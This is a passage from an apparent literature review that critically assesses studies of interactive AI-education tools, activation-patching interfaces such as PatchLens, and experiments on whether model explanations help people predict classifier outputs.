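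Cho and colleagues argue that the advantages appeared where the tool is most interactive. They note that scores were comparatively low on the MLP, which they describe as the only objective without its own interactive elements. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weak. The button that generates the next token is one of the most interactive elements on the page, and it demonstrates exactly what the question about generating text asked. The MLP does have a clickable animation of its matrix multiplication. Most objectives also had only one question, and the correction for multiple comparisons covered the two other groups but not the six objectives. Correcting for the objectives as well, by multiplying the smallest p-value by six, would raise it from 0.011 to 0.066.

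People who watched the video rated their understanding about as high as people who used the tool, yet they did worse on the quiz. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted during the quiz to remembering few details. Cho and colleagues link this to earlier research on illusory understanding, in which a smooth narrative makes people feel they have understood. A study that relied only on self-ratings would have found the tool and the video about equally good.

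They also suggest that experimenting with the tool may help people judge their own understanding more accurately. Testing this would require comparing each person's rating with their score, not just group averages, to see whether the two agree more closely in the tool arm. One participant's comment, which Cho and colleagues quote as praise for the interactive controls, gives some reason for doubt. The participant describes changing the settings to see "how much creativity I want it to have", which is the idea of temperature that the tool was meant to correct.

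### The same lesson without the simulations

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, came closer to testing interactivity itself. They made PDF versions of four interactive tutorials from Google, keeping the explanations but removing the simulations. The tutorials covered diversity, fairness, bias in language models, and the worldviews built into datasets. In the interactive dataset tutorial, readers change how the categories are defined and see the AI's classifications change.

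Participants were English-proficient adults in the United States, and each received one topic in one of three conditions. The researchers analysed data from 605 people, of whom 200 received an interactive tutorial, 201 a PDF and 204 no tutorial. Before and after, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about a realistic case, one on what might go wrong and one on what to do about it. The case was different each time. In one, recruiting software had learned from ten years of mostly male applicants and had begun to favour men. These questions test judgement about using AI more than knowledge of its internals.

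The table shows the average comprehension scores on the second test.

| Topic | Interactive tutorial | PDF | No tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldviews in datasets | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Diversity | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Fairness | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Language models | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

On the first three topics, scores rose between the tests in every condition. Zhao and colleagues conclude that interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy" because the interactive groups improved significantly. But the PDF groups also improved significantly on all three topics, and the groups without a tutorial did so on two. The exception was diversity, where the group without a tutorial rose from 0.63 to 0.71 (p = 0.06) and the interactive group from 0.69 to 0.81 (p < 0.001). Those gains differ by only 4 percentage points, and that difference needs its own significance test.

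The researchers also compared the conditions directly, adjusting for scores on the first test. PDF readers scored about 1 point lower than people with the interactive version (p = 0.64), and people without a tutorial scored about 4 points lower (p = 0.13). With a standard error of about 3 points, the 95% interval for the interactive version's advantage over the PDF runs from about −5 to +7 points. The upper end is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, less than half the advantage Transformer Explainer seems to have had over the blog post and the video. ELIA's null result ruled out very little, but this one makes a large benefit from the simulations unlikely, at least for these tutorials and questions.

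Individual results can look more favourable to interactivity than they are. When participants were asked how to make a system fairer, the interactive group averaged 0.78 and the PDF group 0.65. Zhao and colleagues count this as a clear advantage for the interactive group, but people who had read nothing averaged 0.80.

The best result for the simulations was on transfer to other topics. After answering questions on their own topic, participants answered questions on the other three, and those with no tutorial did significantly worse than the interactive groups (p = 0.001). This analysis controls for participants' scores on their own topic in the same final test. The tutorial may have affected those scores, so the comparison is slightly weaker than one that relies on random assignment alone. The groups without a tutorial also received $2 instead of $4 and may have tried less hard. The PDF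 groups did not differ significantly from the interactive ones (p = 0.19), so the result may show that a tutorial helps, but it is not good evidence that the tutorial needs to be interactive.

### Why scores fell on language models

On the language-model topic, scores fell from the first test to the second in all three conditions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp than fairness or diversity because they are probabilistic and less intuitive, and that learners may need more guidance. The difficulty of the subject could explain why people learned little, but it doesn't explain well why scores also fell among people who had no lesson, since the subject was just as hard on the first test.

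A weak or off-target tutorial is a more plausible part of the explanation. The tutorial was about bias in a model that fills in blanks, while the second test asked about a lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a legal brief and gets citations to cases that do not exist. Someone could learn a lot from the tutorial without getting better at that question. The final scores are consistent with this, since 0.66 and 0.68 with a tutorial are barely higher than 0.63 without one. But a useless tutorial would have left scores unchanged, so something else must have lowered them.

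Scores most likely fell because the second test was harder than the first. Everyone assigned to this topic began with a case about a model that summarised scientific literature and finished with the one about the lawyer, so a harder second case would lower scores whatever people did in between. The fall in the group without a tutorial was not itself significant (p = 0.11), so it could also be due to chance.

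The fairness results show the same problem in reverse. Scores rose 36 points, from 0.39 to 0.75, among people with no tutorial on that topic, and 30 points in the interactive group. The people without a tutorial can hardly have learned that much from answering a few questions. The second test may have been much easier because the task changed. In the first, participants had to find the false statement in a list about gunshot detectors, while in the second they had to select all the true statements about a system for rating delivery drivers. Giving half the participants the two cases in the opposite order would have balanced out such differences.

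This also limits what we can conclude from the rises on the other topics. The gain from 0.53 to 0.67 on worldviews could come from learning, from a difference in difficulty between the two cases, or from both. The problem doesn't affect the comparison between conditions, because everyone with the same topic took the same tests in the same order.

People who used the interactive tutorial on language models rated their general AI literacy higher after it than before (3.77 out of 5, up from 3.56, p < 0.001), although they scored about the same on the final questions as people who had no tutorial.

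### Was it the interactivity?

Based on the result of Cho and colleagues, Transformer Explainer probably teaches beginners a little more in half an hour than either of its two rivals. That is enough for a teacher choosing which to recommend, but a designer can't tell from it which part of the tool to copy, because the three resources had different authors, words, pictures and order of topics. Also, only the video had a set pace, and only the tool had a guide written by the same team that set the learning objectives for the quiz.

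Twenty-six of the 30 people in the tool arm named interactivity as one of the most helpful features, but when they rated the features individually, the 20-step guide came first and the animated flow diagram second. The guide asks users to click on things, but it is largely well-organised text, and its author could add something similar to a video or blog post. The flow diagram would keep much of its clarity as a recording. To separate the effect of interactivity from that of the guide and animations, researchers would need a version of the tool with the same guide and animations but no controls.

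Zhao and colleagues came close to that comparison with their PDFs and found little difference. Their comparison is still imperfect, because removing a simulation removes its examples as well as its controls. Their tutorials were also shorter, with pay based on about 20 minutes of work, and covered the social effects of AI. Interactivity may matter more for understanding a mechanism with many interacting parts, such as attention, than for spotting bias in a hiring system. For now, there is moderate evidence that a good interactive package can beat a good article or video, but only weak evidence that interactivity is the reason.

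People who used the simulations more did not reliably learn more either. Zhao and colleagues counted how often people used the simulations and adjusted for the time they spent. Most of the correlations between use and improvement were weak or not significant, though a few were moderate, such as 0.36 for one kind of activity on the fairness topic. Even the moderate correlations could arise because keener people both click more and learn more.

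### Knowing the design and explaining an answer

Every question in the quiz by Cho and colleagues was about transformers in general. For example, the right answer to "Why use multiple heads in attention?" is the same for GPT-2 as for a far larger model, whatever the prompt. This knowledge stays useful as models change, so it makes sense to teach it with a small, old model that can run in a browser. But someone could get all seven questions right without being able to explain why GPT-2 gave a particular output.

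Two models with the same architecture can continue the Colosseum prompt differently because they learned different parameters in training. The reason for an answer lies in those parameters and in how the model applies them to the prompt. Transformer Explainer shows some of this. A user can type the prompt and see how strongly, in one head, the last token draws on each piece of "Colosseum". But the tool runs the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 144 heads, and a large attention weight in one head does not establish that the answer depended on it. Users can change the prompt and how the model chooses among its candidate tokens, but they cannot change the calculation in between.

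Explaining one answer requires a way to change the calculation that produced it, such as activation patching. Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens, which offers activation patching, with Transformer Explainer.

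## Does changing a model's internal states help people learn how it works?

PatchLens lets people do activation patching, which researchers normally do in code, by dragging one cell onto another in a web browser. Lincroft and colleagues built it because teaching tools show what a transformer is made of but don't let people intervene in its calculations, and the tools that do are built for people with a research background. In a randomized comparison with Transformer Explainer, PatchLens users wrote many more of their own prompts and found the session less demanding. They also scored somewhat lower on a knowledge test, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

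### What one patch shows

In the Eiffel Tower example, the layer-20 cell at "Tower" lists "France" and "Paris". Dragging it onto "um" changes the Colosseum answer from "Rome" to "Paris". This takes three runs of the model. The first two process the prompts unchanged, and PatchLens displays each as a grid. In the third, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again with the activation from "Tower" replacing its own at that one spot. The result appears as a third grid below the other two.

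Colours in the third grid show how far the change spread. The inserted cell is blue, the later cells whose values changed are purple, and the cells the patch did not reach are pink.

In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, the patch shows that this activation is sufficient for "Paris", but not that it is necessary. To test whether it is necessary, the user could swap the prompts, drag the "um" cell onto "Tower" and see whether "Paris" disappears.

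Even researchers overstate what a successful patch shows. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers often claim to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour after a successful patch, even though other parts of the model might produce the same effect. In a pilot check of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, they judged that roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. Beginners are unlikely to be more careful without help. Lincroft and colleagues say that a tool should state the limits of a patch where the user reads the result, and concede that PatchLens only partly does so.

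Because PatchLens displays activations as words, users can easily miss that dragging "France" and "Paris" moves the whole activation, including anything in it that the logit lens misses. The patch shows that something in the activation changed the answer, and the listed words are only a good guess at what it was. Lincroft and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that a user who makes this patch establishes that the answer depended on the tokens they read in the cell.

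A patch that changes nothing is even harder for a beginner to interpret. A researcher would know to look elsewhere in the model or revise the prompts, but a newcomer can't distinguish the result from broken software. The team therefore checked every prompt and patch in the guided tutorial beforehand so that learners' first experiments would work.

### A workshop and a pilot

The design grew out of a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students who had no background in machine learning research. They worked through a programming notebook that applied the logit lens to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then explored a question of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One wanted to know whether gender stereotypes show up in the middle layers and typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the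 last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was still unsure how to draw a firm conclusion about the model from this, and one prompt is too little evidence for one.

The students had little trouble asking questions and writing single prompts, but they struggled to turn them into experiments. Ten of the 13 were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps, the usual way to plot logit lens results. Many were confused to learn that the model predicts a next token at every position, and discussing this took up much of the session. Several asked for a way to test whether the model uses what the lens shows, which is why PatchLens includes patching.

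Most of the students said their understanding of how language models produce text had grown. Their confidence in explaining it rose for some and fell for others, and those whose confidence fell had been the most confident at the start. One student with a computer science background reported understanding "a lot less" than before. Lincroft and colleagues think the students who lost confidence were correcting an inflated view of their own knowledge, since they were making competent observations at the same time. That is plausible, but people who start near the top of a scale also have the most room to fall, and surveys and field notes aren't enough to tell a corrected view from a confused one.

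Ten students from a later cohort of the same summer school tried the first complete version of PatchLens for two hours, after a short introduction from an instructor. Nine of them filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, with 68 as the usual benchmark. Their scores averaged 51.9 and ranged from 32.5 to 75. The students could not navigate the tool without outside help, so the team added a walkthrough. Two students had lost confidence in PatchLens because stray spaces at the end of a prompt produced misleading output, a bug that the team fixed. Two found the screen crowded, but the team kept the dense grid because it shows the whole progression across the layers at once.

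### Thirteen questions

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people on Prolific who had at least a moderate interest in how AI language tools work but no formal background in AI. They excluded anyone who had done AI research or model development, held a specialised degree or taught the subject at university. Most participants already knew chatbots well, and 52 of the 61 in the analysis used generative AI at least several times a week. Of the 61, 32 were randomly assigned to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer. The PatchLens group followed a nine-unit tutorial using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The median completion time for the study was 54 minutes, including the surveys. Both groups took the knowledge test only after using their tool.

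The test had 13 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would give an average of 3.25 correct answers. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 and Transformer Explainer users 8.66, a difference of −1.22 (95% interval −2.78 to 0.34). The interval implies a standard error of about 0.78 and a p-value of about 0.12.

The interval includes zero, so this result does not establish that Transformer Explainer taught more. To show instead that the two tools taught equally well, the researchers would have had to choose in advance the largest gap they considered unimportant, such as one question in either direction, and then find that the whole interval lay inside it. This interval extends to a Transformer Explainer lead of nearly three questions, which would matter a great deal on a 13-question test.

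The interval excludes a PatchLens lead of more than about a third of a question, so PatchLens is unlikely to have had a sizeable advantage on this test.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.20 questions, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Transformer Explainer's lead over the blog post and the video was probably smaller than that, so a study of this size could easily miss a real difference between two good teaching tools. Transformer Explainer also came out ahead in all four alternative analyses that Lincroft and colleagues ran, by 0.54 to 1.28 questions. The gap was smallest when they restored six participants they had excluded. One question accounted for a quarter of the gap in the main analysis, and its answer options used a term that the PatchLens tutorial never teaches.

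The two groups also differed before they used the tools. Transformer Explainer users were more interested in learning about AI (by 0.67 standard deviations), while PatchLens users had seen more media coverage of AI (by 0.40) and used generative AI more often (by 0.26). The difference in interest is the most worrying, since more interested people may study more carefully, which would raise the Transformer Explainer scores. But when Lincroft and colleagues adjusted for two imbalanced measures, the gap in scores grew slightly, from 1.22 to 1.28 questions. The imbalances they measured therefore don't seem to explain the gap, though interest is hard to capture in a survey, and the adjusted estimate is even less precise than the original.

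### Nobody had to explain a patch

The 13 questions covered topics such as how a chatbot produces a four-sentence answer, how a "memory" feature gets past conversations to the model, and whether "99% sure" in a reply is any indication of its accuracy. None were about what a cell in the grid means, what happens from one layer to the next, or what a patch shows. Lincroft and colleagues limited the test to what either tool could teach. This was fair to both tools, but it left out patching, which only PatchLens offers. Someone could have learned exactly what the Eiffel Tower patch does and does not prove without scoring any higher.

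The study therefore provides little evidence about whether changing a model's internal states helps people learn how it works. It tested whether a tool that includes patching teaches general facts about chatbots better than one that doesn't. Even if people had learned clearly more with PatchLens, it would have been hard to attribute this to patching, because the tools also differ in the model they run, their tutorial text, the terms they teach and how they draw the model. Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that no condition isolated any of these differences. Testing a version of PatchLens with the logit lens but no patching would have come closer to answering the question.

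It is also unclear how much patching took place, because the paper describes the prompts that people ran but doesn't report how many patches they completed. One participant spent a lot of time on the drag-and-drop step and wrote, "I don't think I got it to work".

Before and after using their tool, participants rated how far they agreed that they could explain why a language model gave one response and not another. This self-rating was the closest the study came to measuring what patching is for. More people's ratings rose in the PatchLens arm than in the other, but the comparison is very imprecise, with an odds ratio of 1.56 (95% interval 0.57 to 4.30, where 1 would mean no difference). Participants also didn't have to explain any responses, so a rise in agreement could reflect a new skill or only a new feeling of competence.

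### Ratings and scores pointed in opposite directions

After the test, participants rated how well they could explain each of the test's nine learning objectives. PatchLens users gave themselves 3.45 out of 5 on average and Transformer Explainer users 3.30, a difference of 0.16 before rounding (95% interval −0.33 to 0.65). On the test itself, PatchLens users got 57% of the questions right and Transformer Explainer users got 67%.

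Lincroft and colleagues argue that the groups differed more in how accurately people judged their own understanding than in their scores. To compare people's ratings of their own understanding with their accuracy, they converted the ratings to percentages, with 1 out of 5 as 0% and 5 as 100%. PatchLens users rated themselves 4.8 points above their accuracy, and Transformer Explainer users rated themselves 10.5 points below theirs.

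That makes a gap of about 15 points between the groups, but only about 4 of those points come from the ratings. The rest come from the test scores, and the difference in scores may be due to chance. The conversion is also arbitrary, as Lincroft and colleagues recognise, because a rating of 3 out of 5 does not mean that someone expects to get half the questions right. With a different conversion, both groups could look overconfident, or neither. The data are therefore only weak evidence that PatchLens makes people overestimate what they know.

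In both arms, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 for PatchLens and 0.52 for Transformer Explainer. It is unclear whether people could tell which topics they had understood. Fifteen of the 61 participants gave all nine objectives the same rating.

### Why did PatchLens users write so many prompts?

The two arms differed most in what people typed. In the PatchLens arm, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the Transformer Explainer arm. The PatchLens users wrote 78 such prompts in total. Similar shares of people in both arms extended the tools' own examples (18 of 32 and 14 of 29), but PatchLens users did so more often.

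Some of this difference comes from what the tools require. The PatchLens grid is empty until the user runs a prompt, so everyone in that arm ran at least one. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence and an animation to watch, and nine of its 29 users never ran a prompt. The PatchLens tutorial also included 18 example prompts and suggestions that learners try one of their own, so those who wrote a new prompt may just have been following instructions.

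Requirements and instructions probably don't fully explain what participants did. They could have completed the tutorial with the supplied examples, but some went well beyond them. Eight people extended prompts they had written themselves, producing 28 further variations. This looks like real experimentation, though by only a quarter of the participants in that arm.

Many of the new prompts kept the form of the tutorial's examples and changed the content. One unit uses the prompt "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is" to show that a model has no access to earlier conversations. One participant rewrote it to ask about a favourite kind of pet, and also asked for their mother's name, claiming to have told the model the day before. Fourteen people made up their own arithmetic patterns after a unit that demonstrates one. Another participant adapted a unit whose examples contradict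 arithmetic, telling the model that cats are made up of small mice to see what it would say about dogs.

Lincroft and colleagues conclude that whether people explore depends less on what a tool permits than on the kinds of questions they have learned to ask from it. This conclusion fits the prompts well and is useful for anyone writing a tutorial, but the study can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that people write prompts when they are asked to. Testing Transformer Explainer with similar examples and suggestions added to its guide would help show how much of the difference comes from the tutorial and how much from the tool.

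The figure of 1 in 29 is surprising because participants in the earlier study by Cho and colleagues rated entering their own text among Transformer Explainer's most useful features. Different definitions may explain part of the discrepancy. One of those participants praised being able to "add my own words to play around", but Lincroft and colleagues would count adding words to the default sentence as extending an example.

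People can learn a lot from writing a prompt if they use it to test a guess about the model. The logs don't record whether people had one, or what they concluded from the result. The group that wrote far more prompts did not score higher on the test.

### Was the interface the hard part?

Participants rated the mental demand of the session from 0 to 10, and the median was 7 for PatchLens and 8 for Transformer Explainer. If we picked one person at random from each group, the PatchLens user would be 38 percentage points more likely to have given the lower rating than the higher one (95% interval 12 to 61). The p-value is 0.009 and would stay below 0.05 after correcting for the study's four measures of experience. PatchLens also scored better on usability, engagement and how easy the explanations were to follow, but none of those differences was clear. Its usability score of 59.1 was higher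 than in the pilot, which had different participants and a different setting, but both tools were still below the benchmark of 68.

Lower demand does not mean that people learned more efficiently, though it is welcome, especially in a tool that has beginners intervene in a large model. PatchLens teaches almost none of the field's vocabulary beyond "token" and "next-token prediction", whereas Transformer Explainer introduces embeddings, attention heads and sampling parameters. A lesson that leaves out the harder terms should feel easier, whether or not it includes patching.

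Lincroft and colleagues go further and argue that showing people a model's internals gave them less trouble with the material and more with the interface. Their evidence is participants' answers to three open questions about what was most helpful, what was most confusing and what they would improve. The answers averaged about 15 words. Two of the researchers sorted them into categories, with only modest agreement before they discussed their differences. The table shows how many people in each arm mentioned each kind of difficulty, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

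| Difficulty mentioned | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or performing an action | 11 | 3 |
| Understanding what rows, layers, cells or values mean | 12 | 7 |
| Clutter or poor layout | 6 | 3 |
| Poor usability in general | 1 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar terms or assumed knowledge | 3 | 13 |
| Being confused or not understanding | 2 | 10 |
| Too much information at once | 6 | 9 |

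The first and fifth rows support their argument. PatchLens users complained more about operating the tool, and Transformer Explainer users complained more about terminology. The terminology gap is probably too wide to be due to chance alone. But people can't complain about terms they never met, so the gap may only reflect differences in what the two tutorials covered. The comparison can't show that difficulty moved, because that would require people to find the same material easier in PatchLens, and the two groups studied different material.

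The second row is harder to reconcile with the argument. It contains the most common complaint about PatchLens, which Lincroft and colleagues treat as a problem with the interface. But each column in PatchLens is a layer of the model and each cell is a reading of an activation, so someone who doesn't understand what the layers and cells mean has failed to understand part of the material. If we count these complaints as difficulty with the material, PatchLens users no longer seem to have struggled mainly with the controls. The fourth row also weakens the argument, since vague complaints about usability were much more common among Transformer Explainer users.

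People can only write about difficulties they notice. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database won't say the topic is confusing. PatchLens users rarely described themselves as confused, but they got 43% of the test questions wrong, so the small number of complaints is not good evidence that the material was easy.

Lincroft and colleagues also use these answers to question an idea they attribute to Zhao and colleagues, that language models are an inherently hard subject. They suggest that the way the tutorial represented the model may have lowered scores on that topic in the earlier study. That can't be the whole explanation, since scores also fell among people who saw no tutorial.

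Six of the 32 PatchLens users said they struggled at first but found the interface easier as they went on, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. One PatchLens user wrote that following the transitions between layers "took a little getting used to at first". If this is common, an hour-long session that includes surveys and a test may be too short to judge what people can learn from patching, because many participants will have spent much of it learning to use the grid.

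## Can people predict a model's behaviour better after seeing inside it?

The PatchLens study tested knowledge of general facts about chatbots, which someone can have without being able to predict what a particular model will do next. In a prediction test, participants study a model, with or without explanations of its outputs, and then try to predict new outputs. Explanations have seldom clearly improved people's predictions in these tests, which mostly used small classifiers. Neural Transparency comes closer to the question with an interface that turns a chatbot's activations into personality scores, but it did not test whether people predicted the chatbot's behaviour better after seeing the scores.

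### Forward and counterfactual tests

In a forward test, participants predict a model's output for a new input. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) ran one in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, using models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants first studied reviews with the model's verdicts, and some groups also saw highlights on the words that had influenced each verdict. They then guessed the model's verdict on new reviews without highlights. One practice review complains about rude staff and a dusty room, and mentions a weekend trip by "My family and I". It reads as genuine, but the model called it fake with about 98% confidence, and the highlights suggest that it associated "My" and "family" with fake reviews. A participant who remembered this would have a reason to guess "fake" when another review mentioned the reviewer's family.

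In a counterfactual test, participants see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered version of the input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used one-sentence film reviews that a small neural network had classified as positive or negative. The network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. A program then changed the sentence to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Some participants saw an explanation from LIME, a method that gives words weights for or against an output. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a weight of only −0.23. The altered sentence kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with a similar word, so the output would probably stay positive, and it did. Three of six answers were right before participants saw an explanation from LIME or another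 method, and five of six were right afterwards.

The result of either test is a difference:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

Hase and Bansal measured the same people's prediction accuracy before and after showing them explanations. In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants were also seeing the examples and inputs for the second time. A group that did both rounds without explanations would have shown how much practice contributes. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing separate groups.

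### What can give the answer away

Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed the forward test, in which people predict a model's output from the input and an explanation. In this form the test is often too easy because, as Hase and Bansal point out, many explanations reveal the output. LIME explanations, for example, include a predicted probability, so a participant could copy the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore hid the explanations during forward tests, as did Arora and colleagues. In a counterfactual test, the explanation can usually stay on the screen because it concerns the original input, not the altered one.

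Participants can also do well by judging the review's sentiment themselves and ignoring the model. The film-review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so anyone who always named the true sentiment would predict its output equally often. Hase and Bansal chose their test items so that the model was wrong on half of them, so this strategy would score 50%, the same as guessing. Similarly, half of their altered inputs changed the model's output. They also required an answer to every question. If participants can skip the hard ones, an explanation that covers only a few easy cases looks better than it is.

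Researchers can also separate predicting the model from solving the task by choosing a task that people can't reliably solve. Arora and colleagues used fake hotel reviews, which people spot only about 60% of the time, while their two models were right 88% and 90% of the time. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) hid what the task was about in *Rules or Weights?*. One of their classifiers sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous, but participants saw only the labels "Type 1" and "Type 2".

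These controls are harder to apply to a chatbot, because much of what it writes is as easy to guess as "Rome" for the Colosseum prompt. A fair test needs many prompts where the model does something surprising.

### Small gains, if any

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten came back for a second test with different material, and the researchers analysed 2,166 answers from 39 tests. They compared five kinds of explanation on the film reviews and on a set of personal records. A second small network used these records to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

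Participants correctly predicted 63% of the outputs on the film reviews before they saw explanations. The explanations changed this by between −1.9 and +3.8 points, with margins of error of 9 to 13 points, so the study found no clear gain on text but could easily have missed a moderate one. LIME raised accuracy on the personal records by 11.3 points (±8.8). Explanations that showed a similar known example, called a prototype, raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (±8.6).

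The p-values of 0.014 and 0.032 overstate the evidence for those two gains. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, and about one of those would reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped anyone. The study also covered ten combinations of explanation and data, so each had only about four tests on average. Any benefit from practice would have inflated the measured gains.

One of the failures shows why an accurate explanation may not help. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. A method called Anchor explained this with the rule that if the review contains "bittersweet", the model will very probably call it positive. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and participants couldn't use it to predict the output. The explanation showed that the word was close to sufficient for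 a positive output, but not whether it was necessary. A successful activation patch also doesn't show whether the activation is necessary, so someone who has seen one may be no better at predicting what happens when the activation is missing.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output, on a scale from 1 to 7. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The ratings were therefore little or no guide to which explanations helped. A combination of four explanations was among the highest rated on both kinds of data, but did not clearly improve accuracy on either.

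### Changing an output without predicting it

Hase and Bansal's participants could only read examples, and some found it hard to remember them during the test. Arora and colleagues let their 173 crowdworkers edit each review and watch the model's verdict and confidence change as they typed. The crowdworkers averaged 7.5 edits per review over 20 practice and 10 test reviews, so each person effectively saw the model's response to about 225 inputs. A test review followed every two practice reviews, which left less time to forget.

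For each review, participants predicted the model's verdict, then tried to lower its confidence in that verdict by editing the review without changing what it said about the hotel. The table shows the results for BERT, an early language model that Arora and colleagues had trained to classify the reviews. Each group had about 25 people. LIME and integrated gradients are two ways to choose which words to highlight. For the last two groups, the researchers trained a much simpler model to imitate BERT and took the highlights from that. The last group also saw a list of the 20 words most strongly tied to each verdict in the simpler model.

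| Help during practice | Verdicts predicted correctly | Test reviews flipped to the other verdict | Average drop in confidence on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients highlights | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from the simple model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same highlights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

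No explanation clearly improved prediction. The largest estimated gain was 3.4 points (95% interval −2.0 to 8.8), so gains of ten points or more are unlikely. Every group could edit the reviews, so the study does not show how much editing helps, but people who edited without explanations predicted only slightly better than chance.

However, the word lists did help people change the model's verdicts, raising the share of flipped reviews by about 19 points (95% interval 11 to 27), even though the lists were no longer on screen during the test. The same people predicted verdicts no better than those who had no help. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations between words and verdicts without understanding how the model combines them. People may be able to flip a verdict by remembering some words and adding or removing them until the model's confidence falls, whereas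 predicting a verdict requires them to weigh everything in the review at once.

Arora and colleagues also claim a benefit for people who saw the weights of a second, purely linear classifier. They report that this group lowered that model's confidence significantly more than a group without explanations, but their table gives a difference of 2.9 points with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, which is not significant at the usual cutoff.

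A user who has learned to turn "Rome" into "Paris" by dragging a cell in a tool like PatchLens has some practical knowledge of the model, but may be unable to predict which other patches will work. Researchers should test both whether users can change the model's output and whether they can predict it.

### Reading a rule and remembering it

Rawshan and colleagues tested 340 people from Prolific on small neural networks that classified mushrooms or wines from six attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content. One group's explanations were decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A second group saw weights, which they could multiply by the attributes before adding up the results. A third group saw a mixture. Each participant completed 40 forward trials and 40 counterfactual ones. The explanation was on the screen in only some trials.

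People correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs when the tree was on the screen and 63.9% when it was hidden. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. In the other two groups, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. Rawshan and colleagues reasonably conclude that trees are harder to remember than weights.

Everyone in the study saw explanations, so these differences are not gains as the formula above defines them. People working without the tree had used it in other trials and could still remember parts of it. They had also learned from feedback on earlier answers. Measuring how much the explanations taught would require a group that never saw one.

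The trials with a visible explanation also nearly reveal the answer. The researchers hid the explanation's prediction, but anyone can work it out by following the branches of a tree. Because they chose the items so that the explanation agreed with the classifier 90% of the time, a person who followed every branch correctly would score 90% without learning anything from earlier trials. A score of 79% in these trials at least partly measures how well people read the display.

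In the counterfactual trials, participants had to change one attribute to make the classifier give the other answer. On wine, the weights group succeeded 43.6% of the time and the tree group 26.8%, but the groups didn't differ significantly on mushrooms. The best explanation for forward prediction also varied. The tree group did 13 points better than the weights group on mushrooms when the explanation was visible, and the weights group did 8 points better on wine when it was hidden. A result from one dataset therefore can't show that one form of explanation is generally better.

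The results may not apply to everyone who would use such a display, because Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a short comprehension check, nearly as many as they kept. Screening makes sense in a study of how people reason with an explanation they understand, but it leaves out how often people fail to understand it.

### Simulated participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and most can compare only a few explanations. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed screening explanations with software first. Its method, SimEvals, trains a machine learning model on the information a participant would see. For a forward test, the researcher trains this stand-in on many inputs and their explanations to predict the original model's outputs, then tests it on new inputs. If it does much better with one kind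 of explanation than with another, the first is the better candidate for a study with people.

Chen and colleagues compared SimEvals with earlier user studies, including Hase and Bansal's, and with a new one of their own. They report that large differences between explanations in the simulation matched large differences in the studies with people. They also say that SimEvals should inform studies with people, not replace them. The simulated user's accuracy doesn't predict how well people will do, because it has no cognitive biases and isn't shown the layout or the pictures.

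SimEvals can show whether an explanation contains information that helps with a task. An explanation that fails this check is a poor choice for an expensive study, unless people could combine it with background knowledge that the stand-in lacks. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because people may not be able to find or use the information. In the forward version, the stand-in also receives an explanation of the input it is tested on, which Hase and Bansal deliberately withheld from people. An explanation could therefore pass easily by containing the answer, even if it taught people nothing about the model's other outputs.

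Rawshan and colleagues built a simulated user called CoXAM, with an imperfect memory and a penalty for time spent thinking. For forward prediction, its average accuracy across 12 conditions correlated with people's at 0.91 and was typically within about two percentage points of theirs. For counterfactual trials, the correlation was 0.72. But the team had tuned CoXAM to each participant's answers and then compared it with the same participants, so the match shows that it can reproduce a finished study. It would have to predict the results of a new study to replace a pilot.

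CoXAM is more useful as a source of ideas about how people reason. It attributes about 43% of the counterfactual trials in the tree group to people repeating a change they had made before, whether or not it suited the new case. The figure is inferred from a fitted model, though some participants in an earlier study by the team described doing this.

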